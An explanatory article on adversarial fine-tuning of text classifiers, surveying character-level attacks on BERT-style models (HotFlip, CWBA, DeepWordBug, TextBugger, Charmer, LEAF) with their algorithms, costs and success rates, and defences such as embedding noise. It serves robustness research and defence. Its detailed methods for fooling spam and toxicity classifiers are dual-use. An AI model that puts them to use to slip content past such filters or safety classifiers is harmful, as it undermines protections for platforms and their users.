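# Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Text Classifiers: White-Box and Black-Box Training and Robustness to Character-Level Attacks

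## Character-level attacks, attacker access and adversarial fine-tuning

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories: spam or not spam, a positive or a negative review, news about sport or about business. Many classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of general text. Developers then train it further on labelled examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, usually mixed with unaltered text. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier errs while a human reader would still give it the original label. (The phrase "adversarial fine-tuning" also has an unrelated use, for malicious fine-tuning, in which someone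 trains a model further in order to strip its safeguards or make it behave harmfully.)

Very small changes to a text can change a classifier's output. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news sentence about the 100th birthday of South Africa's Soweto township, which the paper's classifier labelled World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label the sentence Science and Technology with 95% confidence. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which Hosseini and colleagues drastically changed the toxicity scores of Google's Perspective service by adding spaces or dots between characters. People who send spam or abuse have a reason to look for such changes.

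A character-level attack inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps individual characters, while a word-level attack replaces whole words or tokens, usually with near-synonyms.

### From characters to tokens

BERT, the pretrained model used in much of this research, processes text as word pieces rather than letters. A subword tokenizer first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) explains that this is a compromise between covering every word that may appear and limiting computation. The model turns each piece into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) examines a classifier with 12 such layers. The model then gives each category a score and chooses the label with the highest score.

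Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, show what a typo does at the first of these steps. BERT's tokenizer splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Adding a stray "s" to make "robustnesss" produces "robust", "##ness" and "##s", so both original pieces remain. Other typos preserve less of the word. When the researchers changed "inspire" to "inspird" in a film review, the tokenizer returned "ins", "##pi" and "##rd". These fragments have no evident connection with inspiration, although a human reader would still understand the misspelled word.

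A typo's effect on accuracy depends heavily on which word it is in. BERT correctly labelled 92.9% of a standard set of film-review sentences. When Sun and colleagues put one typo in the word to which the model's error was most sensitive, accuracy fell to about 70% (the paper gives both 69.0% and 70.3%). Accuracy was 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and 91.7% with one in the word to which the error was least sensitive. Their procedure tries several typos in the chosen word and stops if one changes the model's answer, so these figures reflect deliberate attacks more than accidental typos.

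In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared five families of tokenizer and found that, with a tenth of the text corrupted, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. To test whether tokenization was responsible for the disturbance, they gave the same training to three subword models and to CANINE, a model that reads single characters. With random noise in a tenth of the characters, CANINE kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity task, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. Small input differences can also grow inside the network. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* reports that, in 500 texts, the differences produced by minimal token replacements grew from layer to layer, except at the last layer.

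Tokenization is only part of the explanation. Tao and colleagues found that when a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit displaced the model's representation about three times as far. Reading characters instead of subwords may help against random noise, but it did not protect the news classifier that failed on "mooP" from an attacker. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a single edit often pushed that classifier's internal representation of a word towards a different word, so that "taln", from "talk", lay closest to "tall".

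### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the usual measure of how much an attacker has changed a text. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The common character edits have these edit distances.

| Edit | Example | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | "oh!" to "ooh!" | 1 |
| Deletion | "school" to "schol" | 1 |
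| Replacement | "Hello" to "Hallo" | 1 |
| Swap of two neighbouring characters | "school" to "shcool" | 2 |
| Keyboard typo (replacement by a nearby key) | "own" to "9wn" | 1 |
| Look-alike character | Latin "a" to Cyrillic "а" | 1 |

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give "Hello" and "Haloo" as an example of distance 2. The "e" becomes "a" and the second "l" becomes "o", and no single edit would be enough. A swap counts as two edits because the measure has no swap operation.

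Edit distance counts changes but does not measure how visible they are. Replacing a character with a look-alike counts the same as any other replacement, even though the text looks the same on screen. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering test texts, includes this type of edit. People read the same word, but the model receives different character codes and tokens. A single edit can also reverse the meaning, as when one replacement turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", and a classifier that then changes its label has made no error. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced this danger by allowing an edit only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary. They then checked the altered texts with human annotators, whose median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones.

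### k-robustness

The perturbation set of a text contains every altered version that an attacker is allowed to use. If the only limit is k edits, the set for a text x, written S_k(x), contains every string within edit distance k of x. A classifier is k-robust at x if it gives every string in S_k(x) the same label as x.

k-robustness is a property of a classifier at one text, and it compares the classifier's answers after edits with its answer on the original. A classifier that mislabels x and gives the same wrong label after every edit is therefore k-robust at x. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a stricter condition, under which the correct category must outscore all others for every string in the set. The stricter condition is the relevant one for anyone who needs correct answers under attack.

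Checking either condition by brute force soon becomes impractical as the number of allowed edits grows. For a text of n characters and an alphabet of a characters, at most (a + 1)(2n + 1) strings lie within one edit. If n and a are both 100, that is 20,301 strings, which a computer can check. For two edits, the corresponding upper bound is above 400 million. Attackers and defenders therefore search only a small part of the set, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

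Robustness can be proved in some cases. The 2025 paper bounds how much one edit can change the margin, which is the correct category's score minus a rival's. If the margin is m and one edit can change it by at most G, the rival cannot tie or overtake the correct category in fewer than m/G edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the method certified correct answers for 38.80% of texts at a distance of one edit and 13.93% at two. These are lower bounds, since a text that the method cannot certify may still be safe. They also come from convolutional networks, a simpler design than BERT, trained specially to keep G small.

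### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can search the set depends on what they can learn about the model. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, sort text attacks into four classes on this basis, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change at each point of the input would affect the loss (the number that training tries to reduce). NIST uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data and any defences in place. The other levels are all forms of black-box access. An attacker with score-query access submits texts and receives a score for each category. If an edit lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 80%, the attacker can see the drop and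 build on that edit. With label-only access, which both sources call decision-based, the attacker sees only the winning category and cannot tell an edit that nearly works from one that does nothing.

Queries take time and can attract attention. Zang and colleagues cite a score-based word-level attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average to produce one adversarial example. NIST, which covers images and other data as well as text, reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. Limiting queries may therefore make attacks slower and more expensive without preventing them.

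The last level is no-query access, where the attacker never consults the target. Random character edits belong here, and Zang and colleagues consider them weak and easy to repel. Character-level attacks are thought to be easy to repel largely because some defences correct misspelt words before classification. A 2024 paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues disputes this view. They found that such defences work only while the attacker follows strict rules, and that relaxing a single rule could raise the attack success rate (the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors) from 0.96% to 98.09%.

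An attacker who cannot query the target may still be able to use gradients from another model. In a transfer attack, as NIST describes it, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to make adversarial examples and submits them to the target. Some versions query the target when training the substitute, and others do not. Calling an attack "black-box" therefore does not fully specify the threat model. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), for instance, distinguishes an attacker with one fixed string from an adaptive attacker who sees output probabilities, tries many strings on each item and keeps the best. It also gives the attacker a "character channel" for changing a text's encoding without changing its appearance.

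### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss low on texts as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an adversary between the data and the loss. They worked with images, where the adversary adds a small disturbance to the pixels. With a perturbation set of strings in its place, the objective becomes

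$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in S_k(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a text with correct label y, D for the distribution of texts, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which selects the allowed version x′ on which the current model has the highest loss. The expectation averages that loss over texts, and the outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce this average. In practice, the attack searches for a harmful alteration of each text, and the training step then uses the altered text with its original label.

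If the loss is small for every string in the set, no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee covers only that set, so a perfect result on one-character edits guarantees nothing about synonyms. It also depends on having found the maximum loss over the set. For images, Mądry and colleagues had reasonable evidence that they had found it. They started a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and reached very similar loss values every time. Text is harder to search because an attacker cannot move gradually from one letter to another. The 2024 paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues cites a proof that finding textual adversarial examples is NP-hard even for simple, convex classifiers, which in practice rules out an efficient method that works in every case.

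Inner searches on text are therefore approximate and may miss the string that raises the classifier's loss the most. Training on random noise is the extreme case. The classifier learns to keep its average loss over random alterations low, but its loss may still be very high on a few strings that an attacker could find.

### How the examples were made, and who attacks later

"White-box" and "black-box" can describe either how the defender made the training examples or what access the later attacker has. The two are independent, and all four combinations occur. "White-box fine-tuning" and "black-box fine-tuning" refer only to how the defender made the training examples.

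| | Later attacker has parameters and gradients | Later attacker has model outputs or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| White-box fine-tuning (gradients helped to make the examples) | The character classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on gradient-chosen replacements, under their own gradient-guided attack | The image classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, under transfer attacks |
| Black-box fine-tuning (examples from queries or random noise) | The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on random character changes, under the same gradient-guided attack | A spam filter that its owner fine-tuned on random typos and that a spammer probes through a public interface |

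(The experiments in the table trained their models from scratch, but the distinction is the same for a pretrained one.)

Each column holds the attacker fixed, so comparing its two entries shows the effect of the choice of training examples. Comparing along a row shows how much the result depends on the attacker. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the same classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against an attacker with gradients and 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. A reader who sees a classifier described as robust to black-box attacks therefore needs to know which attacker produced the figure, which can't be inferred from how the developers made their training data.

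In black-box fine-tuning, the defender makes the examples without gradients, even though they own the model and could compute them. A future attacker may or may not have gradients either way. Making examples without gradients is practical on a subword model, because the gradients relate to tokens, while a character edit changes the tokenization itself. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note in 2024 that the gradient technique of *HotFlip* works only on models that read characters. Their own search uses only the model's outputs and exceeded 95% attack success on every standard benchmark they tried, so examples made without gradients need not be weak.

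Some methods use both gradients and queries. Sun and colleagues use gradients to choose the word, then run the model on each candidate typo to choose the edit. Training on their examples counts as white-box fine-tuning because the method needs gradients.

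## Generating training examples with the model's gradients

An inner search runs on every training text, and its results go out of date as soon as training changes the parameters, so trying every edit would take far too long. A single backward pass, which training already uses to compute gradients, can estimate the effect of every possible character replacement. Ebrahimi and colleagues based HotFlip on these estimates.

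### Estimating the effect of one replacement

HotFlip works on classifiers that receive each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, therefore moves the input in the direction of a vector with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else.

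For each entry, the gradient of the loss J gives the rate at which the loss would change if that entry rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the flip vector removes every term except two, so the estimated change in loss from a flip at position i is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the gradient entries at the position of the "d" in "mood" are −0.4 for "d", 1.1 for "P" and 0.3 for "k". The estimated rise in loss is 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5 for "mooP" and 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7 for "mook", so "mooP" ranks higher. Subtracting the entry for the current character doesn't change the ranking within one position, because every candidate there replaces the same character, but it matters between positions. If the entry for "m" were 0.9 and its best replacement had 1.6, the estimated rise for that flip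 would be only 0.7, although 1.6 is the largest entry in the word.

The model's first layer turns each one-hot vector into an embedding, so the difference above also equals the inner product of the gradient at the embedding and the step from the embedding of a to the embedding of b. A flip scores high when it moves the embedding in a direction that increases the loss.

This first-order estimate assumes that the slope of the loss at the original character stays the same all the way to the new one. A flip is a full, discrete step, and the slope may change over that step, so the estimate may be inaccurate. The search can still work as long as the estimates rank the edits in roughly the right order.

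### Insertions, deletions and swaps

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of flips. Each word occupies a fixed number of slots, with padding after the last letter. Inserting "x" in the middle of "mood" to make "moxod" changes the third slot from "o" to "x", the fourth from "d" to "o" and the fifth from padding to "d". The estimated change in loss is the sum of the three flip estimates. A deletion shifts the later letters back one slot. Deleting "l" from "talk" to make "tak" changes the third slot from "l" to "k" and the fourth from "k" to padding.

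Edits that involve more flips have longer vectors and so tend to get larger scores. To compare edits fairly, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each vector by its length, which is √(2N) for N flips. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) added swaps of neighbouring characters, which amount to two flips, and found that dividing by length had little effect.

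Insertions and deletions also take longer to generate than flips, by a factor equal to the maximum word length, so the HotFlip experiments used only flips for training. When all three edits were allowed, the attack used flips about 80% of the time and deletions twice as often as insertions.

### Combining several edits

One edit is often not enough, and the two edits that score highest separately may not be the best pair. The search therefore has to balance the strength of the attack against the amount of computation. For example, it might have to edit a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 100, a limit of 20 edits and, for beam search, a width of 10.

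| Search | How it chooses | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Takes all 20 edits from a single gradient and applies them together | 1 |
| Greedy | Applies the best edit, computes a new gradient and repeats | 20 |
| Beam | Does the same while keeping the 10 best partial sequences at every step | About 200 |
| Beam with exact losses | Runs the classifier on every candidate edit at every step | About 4 million |

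The first three searches also need an equal number of backward passes. One-shot search is the weakest because it computes the gradient only on the original text, and changing one letter of a word may make the scores of the other letters inaccurate. Greedy search recomputes the gradient after each edit but can't undo a bad early choice, while beam search keeps several alternatives. The first version of HotFlip ranked these alternatives by the sum of their estimated gains. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by adding the estimate for the next edit to the true loss after the previous edits.

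Both studies used stronger searches to attack their models but a one-shot search to generate training examples. HotFlip ranked the possible flips across the whole text and flipped 20% of the characters at once. The translation study instead chose the best edit for each word separately, which avoids sorting all the gradients and spreads the edits evenly across the text. With this version, adversarial training took about three times as long as ordinary training. One-shot search is faster, but it trains the classifier on weaker examples than a slower search can find. Ebrahimi and colleagues give this as the main reason their adversarially trained news classifier still had an unacceptably high error rate under attack.

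*White-to-Black* (2019) points out a different inefficiency: HotFlip starts afresh on each text instead of learning from its earlier attacks. It proposes training a second model on HotFlip's output.

### How far to trust the estimate

In the translation study, the researchers applied the best estimated flip to each word of every German sentence in the test set, then compared the actual increase in loss with the sum of the estimates. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 means they rank the sentences identically. The estimates also varied less than the true increases, as one would expect from a straight-line approximation.

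The correlation of 0.61 only indirectly supports using the gradient to rank edits. Each data point was a whole sentence with all its flips, so the correlation measures how well the estimate ranks sentences by the damage done to them. An inner search needs a good ranking of the possible edits within one sentence, which is a slightly different task.

Attack results give a more direct check. The translation study made one edit per word, chosen either by gradient or at random, and compared the results using BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference. Gradient-chosen flips cut the German system's score to 4.50, against 6.87 for random flips. Gradients did not help with swaps, where the score was 4.94 with them and 4.74 without. A flip can use any letter of the alphabet at each position, whereas a swap offers only a choice of position, so the gradient has fewer options to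 rank. All these scores are so low that the translations were nearly useless, and the researchers considered the comparison a poor test on such a brittle system.

Examples made with gradients are also fitted to the model whose gradients were used. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested HotFlip on search models, where an attacker plants passages that the system will rank highly. The passages worked against the model used to generate them but generally failed against others, perhaps because the method relies heavily on one model's gradient. A classifier also changes as it trains, so earlier examples may no longer fit it, which is a reason to keep generating new ones. The translation study did so for every batch in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

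### Why subword models need another approach

BERT and similar models have no input entry for a single character, because their one-hot vectors range over tokens. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token. Changing the "t" to "f" makes "bosfon", which is three tokens: "bo", "##sf" and "##on". The gradient at "boston" has an entry for every token in the vocabulary but none for "bosfon", and replacing one token with another cannot produce three.

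That gradient can estimate the effect of replacing "boston" with another whole token, which is a word-level attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a film-review classifier that takes words as input. To preserve meaning, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, among other constraints. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

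**Substituting word pieces.** Liu and colleagues' attack, CWBA, makes character-level changes by replacing pieces of words. It ranks the words of a text by the size of the gradient at their tokens, then splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if the normal tokenizer would leave it whole, and replaces only the middle. For example, it splits "Dallas" into "da", "##ll" and "##as", and replacing "##ll" with "##11" gives "da11as". The outer pieces are as long as possible because long pieces are less likely to merge with their new neighbours, as BERT's vocabulary contains 65% of all two-letter continuations but only 8% of three-letter ones.

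To find the new middle piece, CWBA replaces the choice of one token with a set of weights π over the whole vocabulary, which add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings,

$$e(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^{V}\pi_j\,e(j)$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary and e(j) is the embedding of token j. The weights come from the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that imitates random sampling while remaining differentiable. Gradient descent can therefore shift weight towards harmful tokens. A blend of tokens may fool the model even when no single token would, so the objective also includes the loss for the highest-weighted token alone. Two further terms penalise pieces that look different from the original, judged by an image-recognition network, or differ from it in length.

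On AG-News, CWBA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%. Much of this drop depended on which words CWBA altered, since accuracy fell only to 54.2% when Liu and colleagues picked words at random. The ordinary tokenizer sometimes divides a word in the altered text differently from the attack. This happened to 31.2% of words but caused only 3% of attacks to fail. A more lasting restriction is that CWBA can make an edit only if the vocabulary has a suitable piece for it.

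CWBA has two weaknesses as a source of training examples. It edits texts heavily, with an average edit distance of 17.3 on AG-News. Human readers classified the altered news texts correctly 80.8% of the time, against 90.3% for the originals, so some examples may no longer match their labels. CWBA is also slow. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 174 seconds per AG-News text on BERT, with an attack success rate of 86.72%. At that speed, attacking each of the 120,000 training texts once, in sequence, would take about 242 days. Their own attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 98.51% of texts, took under 9 seconds per text and needed fewer than 4 edits on average. They were promoting a rival method, but details of the set-up cannot explain such a large difference in time.

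**Choosing from a list.** It is simpler to write out the candidate edits and use the gradient only to choose among them. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, draw one type of edit at random, such as a deletion or a look-alike letter, and apply it at each position in the text in turn. They tokenize every result and select

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\ \big\langle g,\ E(z)-E(x)\big\rangle$$

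Here E(x) and E(z) are the embeddings of the original text and a candidate, and g is the gradient of the loss at E(x). This is the second form of the HotFlip estimate, applied to whole texts instead of single characters. It needs only one gradient for the entire list of candidates, and the model never has to run on the ones that aren't chosen.

The estimate is less reliable here than in a character model. A first-order approximation is reliable only for small steps, and Cohen and colleagues find that edits which break up a token often move the embeddings a long way. One typo split "reactivate" into "react", "via" and "te". Every later token then moves two places along, so the subtraction compares unrelated tokens unless the software realigns the two sequences. The list also needs screening, because deleting a letter from "card" can give "car" as well as "crd". HotFlip's ban on edits that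 produce real words would have excluded "car".

A defender can rely less on the gradient's doubtful estimate of the loss by using the gradient only to choose the word, as in the *Adv-BERT* procedure. The defender can then run the model on each candidate typo to measure the actual loss.

### Adding noise to the embeddings

Another white-box method dispenses with edits altogether. The embeddings are continuous, so training can move them slightly in the direction that increases the loss, much as attacks on images move pixels. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this for text. If s is the sequence of embeddings and L the loss, the added noise is

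$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{s}L(\theta,s,y)$$

The perturbation r has size ε and a direction set by the gradient. The classifier then trains on s + r with the original label. Miyato and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the model could make the perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings.

Computing the noise takes one gradient and requires no search over strings, no tokenizer and no list of edits. Random noise of the same size hardly changes the loss, because in a space with many dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient. In tests on film reviews, every version with gradient-based noise made fewer errors than every version with random noise.

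*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes the noise stronger by taking several steps. After each step, the method computes a new gradient and, if the noise has grown beyond the permitted size, shrinks it back. Ordinary multi-step training needs K forward and backward passes to construct the noise and then trains only on the final point. The same backward passes can supply gradients for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB collects these at all K points and updates the model once with their average. Each text then acts as K slightly different training examples. If training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the same parts should stay off during all K steps so that every step is aimed at the same network.

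Miyato and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text and expressly said that their method was no longer intended as a defence against attackers. A variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. FreeLB, which was not designed to stop attackers either, raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. A displaced embedding corresponds to no word, so an attacker who can only submit text cannot produce it, and a defender cannot read the altered example to check that its label still holds.

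Zhu and colleagues took a more favourable view, arguing that an adversary who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who must write text. That would follow if the permitted noise covered everything an attacker could type, but it does not cover all character edits on a subword model. The noise shifts the embeddings of existing tokens without changing the number of tokens, whereas a character edit can split one token into three. The noise also stays close to the original embeddings, while many character edits produce embeddings far from them.

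Enlarging the region does not solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues' classifier of banking queries reached 72.86% accuracy when trained with noise of up to 0.0001 in each coordinate, but only 4.41% when trained with noise of up to 0.01. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on real flips protected against their attack better than training on embedding noise, even on a character model, where a flip leaves the number of inputs unchanged.

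## Generating training examples without gradients

Without gradients, a defender can alter texts at random, or run the classifier on many altered versions and keep those that most degrade its predictions. These methods differ in computation mainly because random alteration requires no classifier runs, while a thorough search can require thousands for a single text.

### Random noise

The simplest generator replaces a randomly chosen letter with another. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) defined four other kinds of artificial noise and collected real spelling mistakes. They tested all five kinds of noise on translation systems, including a character-based French-to-English model that scored 42.54 BLEU on clean text.

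| Noise | "noise" becomes | BLEU with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of two neighbouring inner letters | "nosie" | 10.52 |
| Scramble of every letter except the first and last | "nisoe" | 9.71 |
| Scramble of the whole word | "iones" | 1.71 |
| Keyboard typo | "noide" | 8.26 |
| Recorded human errors | Depends on the word | 17.42 |

For the human errors, Belinkov and Bisk built look-up tables from sources such as the edit history of French Wikipedia and essays by non-native writers of Czech. They then substituted an error for every word the table covered. The French table covered only 41% of the words in the test texts, which probably explains part of why the damage was milder. Many of the French errors were wrong accents, wrong homophones or wrong verb endings. Wrong homophones are real words, so anyone who wants purely character-level examples has to filter them out.

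Severe noise can also make the original label doubtful. A German speaker easily translated a passage with scrambled inner letters, but even people may not understand a text full of words like "iones".

Random noise usually harms a classifier less than the BLEU scores suggest. Belinkov and Bisk altered a large share of the words, and a translation has to render all of them, whereas a classifier can often find the label from the intact words. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) changed a random 10% of the words in film reviews, which caused errors on at most 2.7% of the texts that their classifiers had labelled correctly. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate, so a defender can draw new noise for every text in every training epoch.

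### Ranking words by their effect

The DeepWordBug attack, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), uses the model's outputs to find the words where edits would most affect the prediction. Its simplest ranking method replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and measures how far the model's score for the original label falls. Two other methods, suited to networks that process text in order, measure how the output changes when a word is added to those before it or to those after it. DeepWordBug then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the highest-ranked words until it reaches the edit limit.

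Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on a convolutional network that reads characters, where the method ranks single characters instead of words. With up to 30 edits per text, accuracy on AG-News fell from 90.0% to 30.8%, compared with 82.4% for the same number of edits at random positions. Across eight datasets, the network lost on average 49% of its original accuracy with DeepWordBug's simplest score, 11% with random positions and 22% when the researchers chose positions by the size of the gradient. This gradient baseline used gradients only to choose positions and, unlike HotFlip, did not estimate the effect of particular replacements, so its result does not show that gradients are useless.

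The type of edit made little difference on a network that reads whole words, because any misspelling outside the model's dictionary, such as "Computnr" or "Compter", became the same "unknown" input. A subword tokenizer usually splits such misspellings into different pieces, so the choice of edit matters more. DeepWordBug picks the letter at random, without checking whether another edit would do more harm.

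TextBugger does check. Without gradients, it first gives each sentence to the classifier separately, discards sentences whose label differs from that of the whole document, and starts with the sentence that the classifier labels most confidently. Within that sentence, it scores each word by removing it. If removing "terrible" lowers the confidence from 95% to 70%, for example, the word scores 25 points. TextBugger then works down the ranking and tries five alterations of each word:

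- a space inside a short word
- a deleted inner letter
- a swap of two inner letters
- a look-alike character or a neighbouring key
- a different word with a similar meaning

The attack keeps the alteration that lowers the classifier's confidence most and stops when the label changes. It ends unsuccessfully if the text's meaning drifts too far from the original, as measured by a separate language model. The fifth alteration is a word-level edit, so a defender who wants only character-level examples has to disable it.

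Li and colleagues ran both attacks on ten sentiment services and models of the time. On long film reviews, TextBugger succeeded on 100% of texts against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, compared with 68.1% and 56.3%, respectively, for DeepWordBug. TextBugger was also faster and changed fewer words. In later tests on BERT, however, DeepWordBug succeeded more often than TextBugger on both film reviews and news. This may be partly because TextBugger's check on meaning rules out edits that DeepWordBug can make.

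### Searching by measured loss

Both attacks rank words by importance and then edit characters within them, but the ranking does not identify which characters in a word are most vulnerable. Neither attack updates its ranking after each edit. Charmer, the 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, searches over individual character positions and measures them again after every edit.

1. List every position where an edit could go. A text of *l* characters has *l* positions for replacing or deleting a character and *l* + 1 gaps for inserting one, which makes 2*l* + 1 in total.
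2. Put a test character, in practice a space, at each position in turn and measure the loss. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
3. Keep the *n* positions with the highest losses.
4. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet as well as the empty character, which deletes whatever is there. Measure the loss each time.
5. Keep the altered text with the highest loss. If the classifier now errs, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new text, until the edit limit is reached.

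The loss here is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the correct one, so the search succeeds when the loss reaches zero.

Steps 2 and 3 eliminate most of the tests. For a text of 50 characters and an alphabet of 60, an exhaustive search for one edit would test up to 61 × 101 = 6,161 altered texts, while Charmer with *n* = 20 tests 101 + 20 × 61 = 1,321. The reduction is greater for longer texts because only the first term of Charmer's total depends on length. For a news item of 844 characters, about the longest in AG-News, the numbers are 103,029 and 2,909.

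The space is only a rough test, because a position where it does little harm may still be vulnerable to another character. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the success rate with one edit rose with *n* but improved little beyond *n* = 20, although the average sentence had 214 positions. Charmer also chooses edits greedily, so it may miss a pair that is harmful only in combination.

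The table gives the 2024 results on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 |
| Charmer, *n* = 1 | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Charmer, *n* = 20 | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |

The other attacks ran at their default settings, but the difference is large and also appears on a much bigger model. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues classified the same reviews with the chat model Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Charmer with *n* = 1 succeeded on 95.47% of texts and DeepWordBug on 50.82%.

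An attack can reach a 100% success rate even if some of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing. Charmer limits the number of edits but allows them to turn one real word into another. In later tests on image captions, it changed "bear" to "beer" and "stop" to "shop". A defender who trains on its output with the original labels needs to filter out such cases.

### Making the search cheap enough for training

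The paper that introduced Charmer also used it as the inner search in training, with a limit of one edit. But Charmer is slow, and the number of evaluations it needs depends on the length of the text, which makes it hard to attack a whole batch at once. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this dependence on length with a method called LEAF.

LEAF keeps Charmer's two stages but samples the candidates. It tries a space at each of ρ random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries ρ random characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss. With ρ = 50, each edit takes 100 evaluations regardless of text length, and the model can process all the candidates for a batch in two rounds. With ρ = 1, each stage has only one candidate, so LEAF makes a random edit.

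The researchers used LEAF to fine-tune the text half of CLIP, a pair of models that map images and captions into a shared space of embeddings. Their objective needs no labels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{x'\in S_k(x_i)}\ \big\lVert f_{0}(x_i)-f_{\theta}(x')\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here f₀ is the original text encoder and f_θ is the encoder being trained. The inner search looks for the edit that moves the caption's embedding furthest from its original position, and training then reduces that distance. The same search would work on a classifier with the ordinary classification loss, although the results below come from CLIP.

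The researchers first compared the attacks by training a small CLIP model for one epoch with each. They then measured the model's robust accuracy (the share of all test texts still classified correctly under attack) on AG-News against Charmer with one edit.

| Attack used in training | Seconds per batch of 128 texts | Accuracy on unaltered text | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, *n* = 20 | 118.19 | 76.70% | 60.17% |
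| Charmer, *n* = 1 | 15.17 | 76.37% | 60.20% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 3.23 | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 1.83 | 76.87% | 58.30% |

LEAF with ρ = 50 was about 37 times as fast as the full version of Charmer, and its robust accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower. The full version of Charmer also had no benefit over the quick one. Apparently, a training attack does not have to find the most damaging edit every time, as long as it regularly finds damaging ones.

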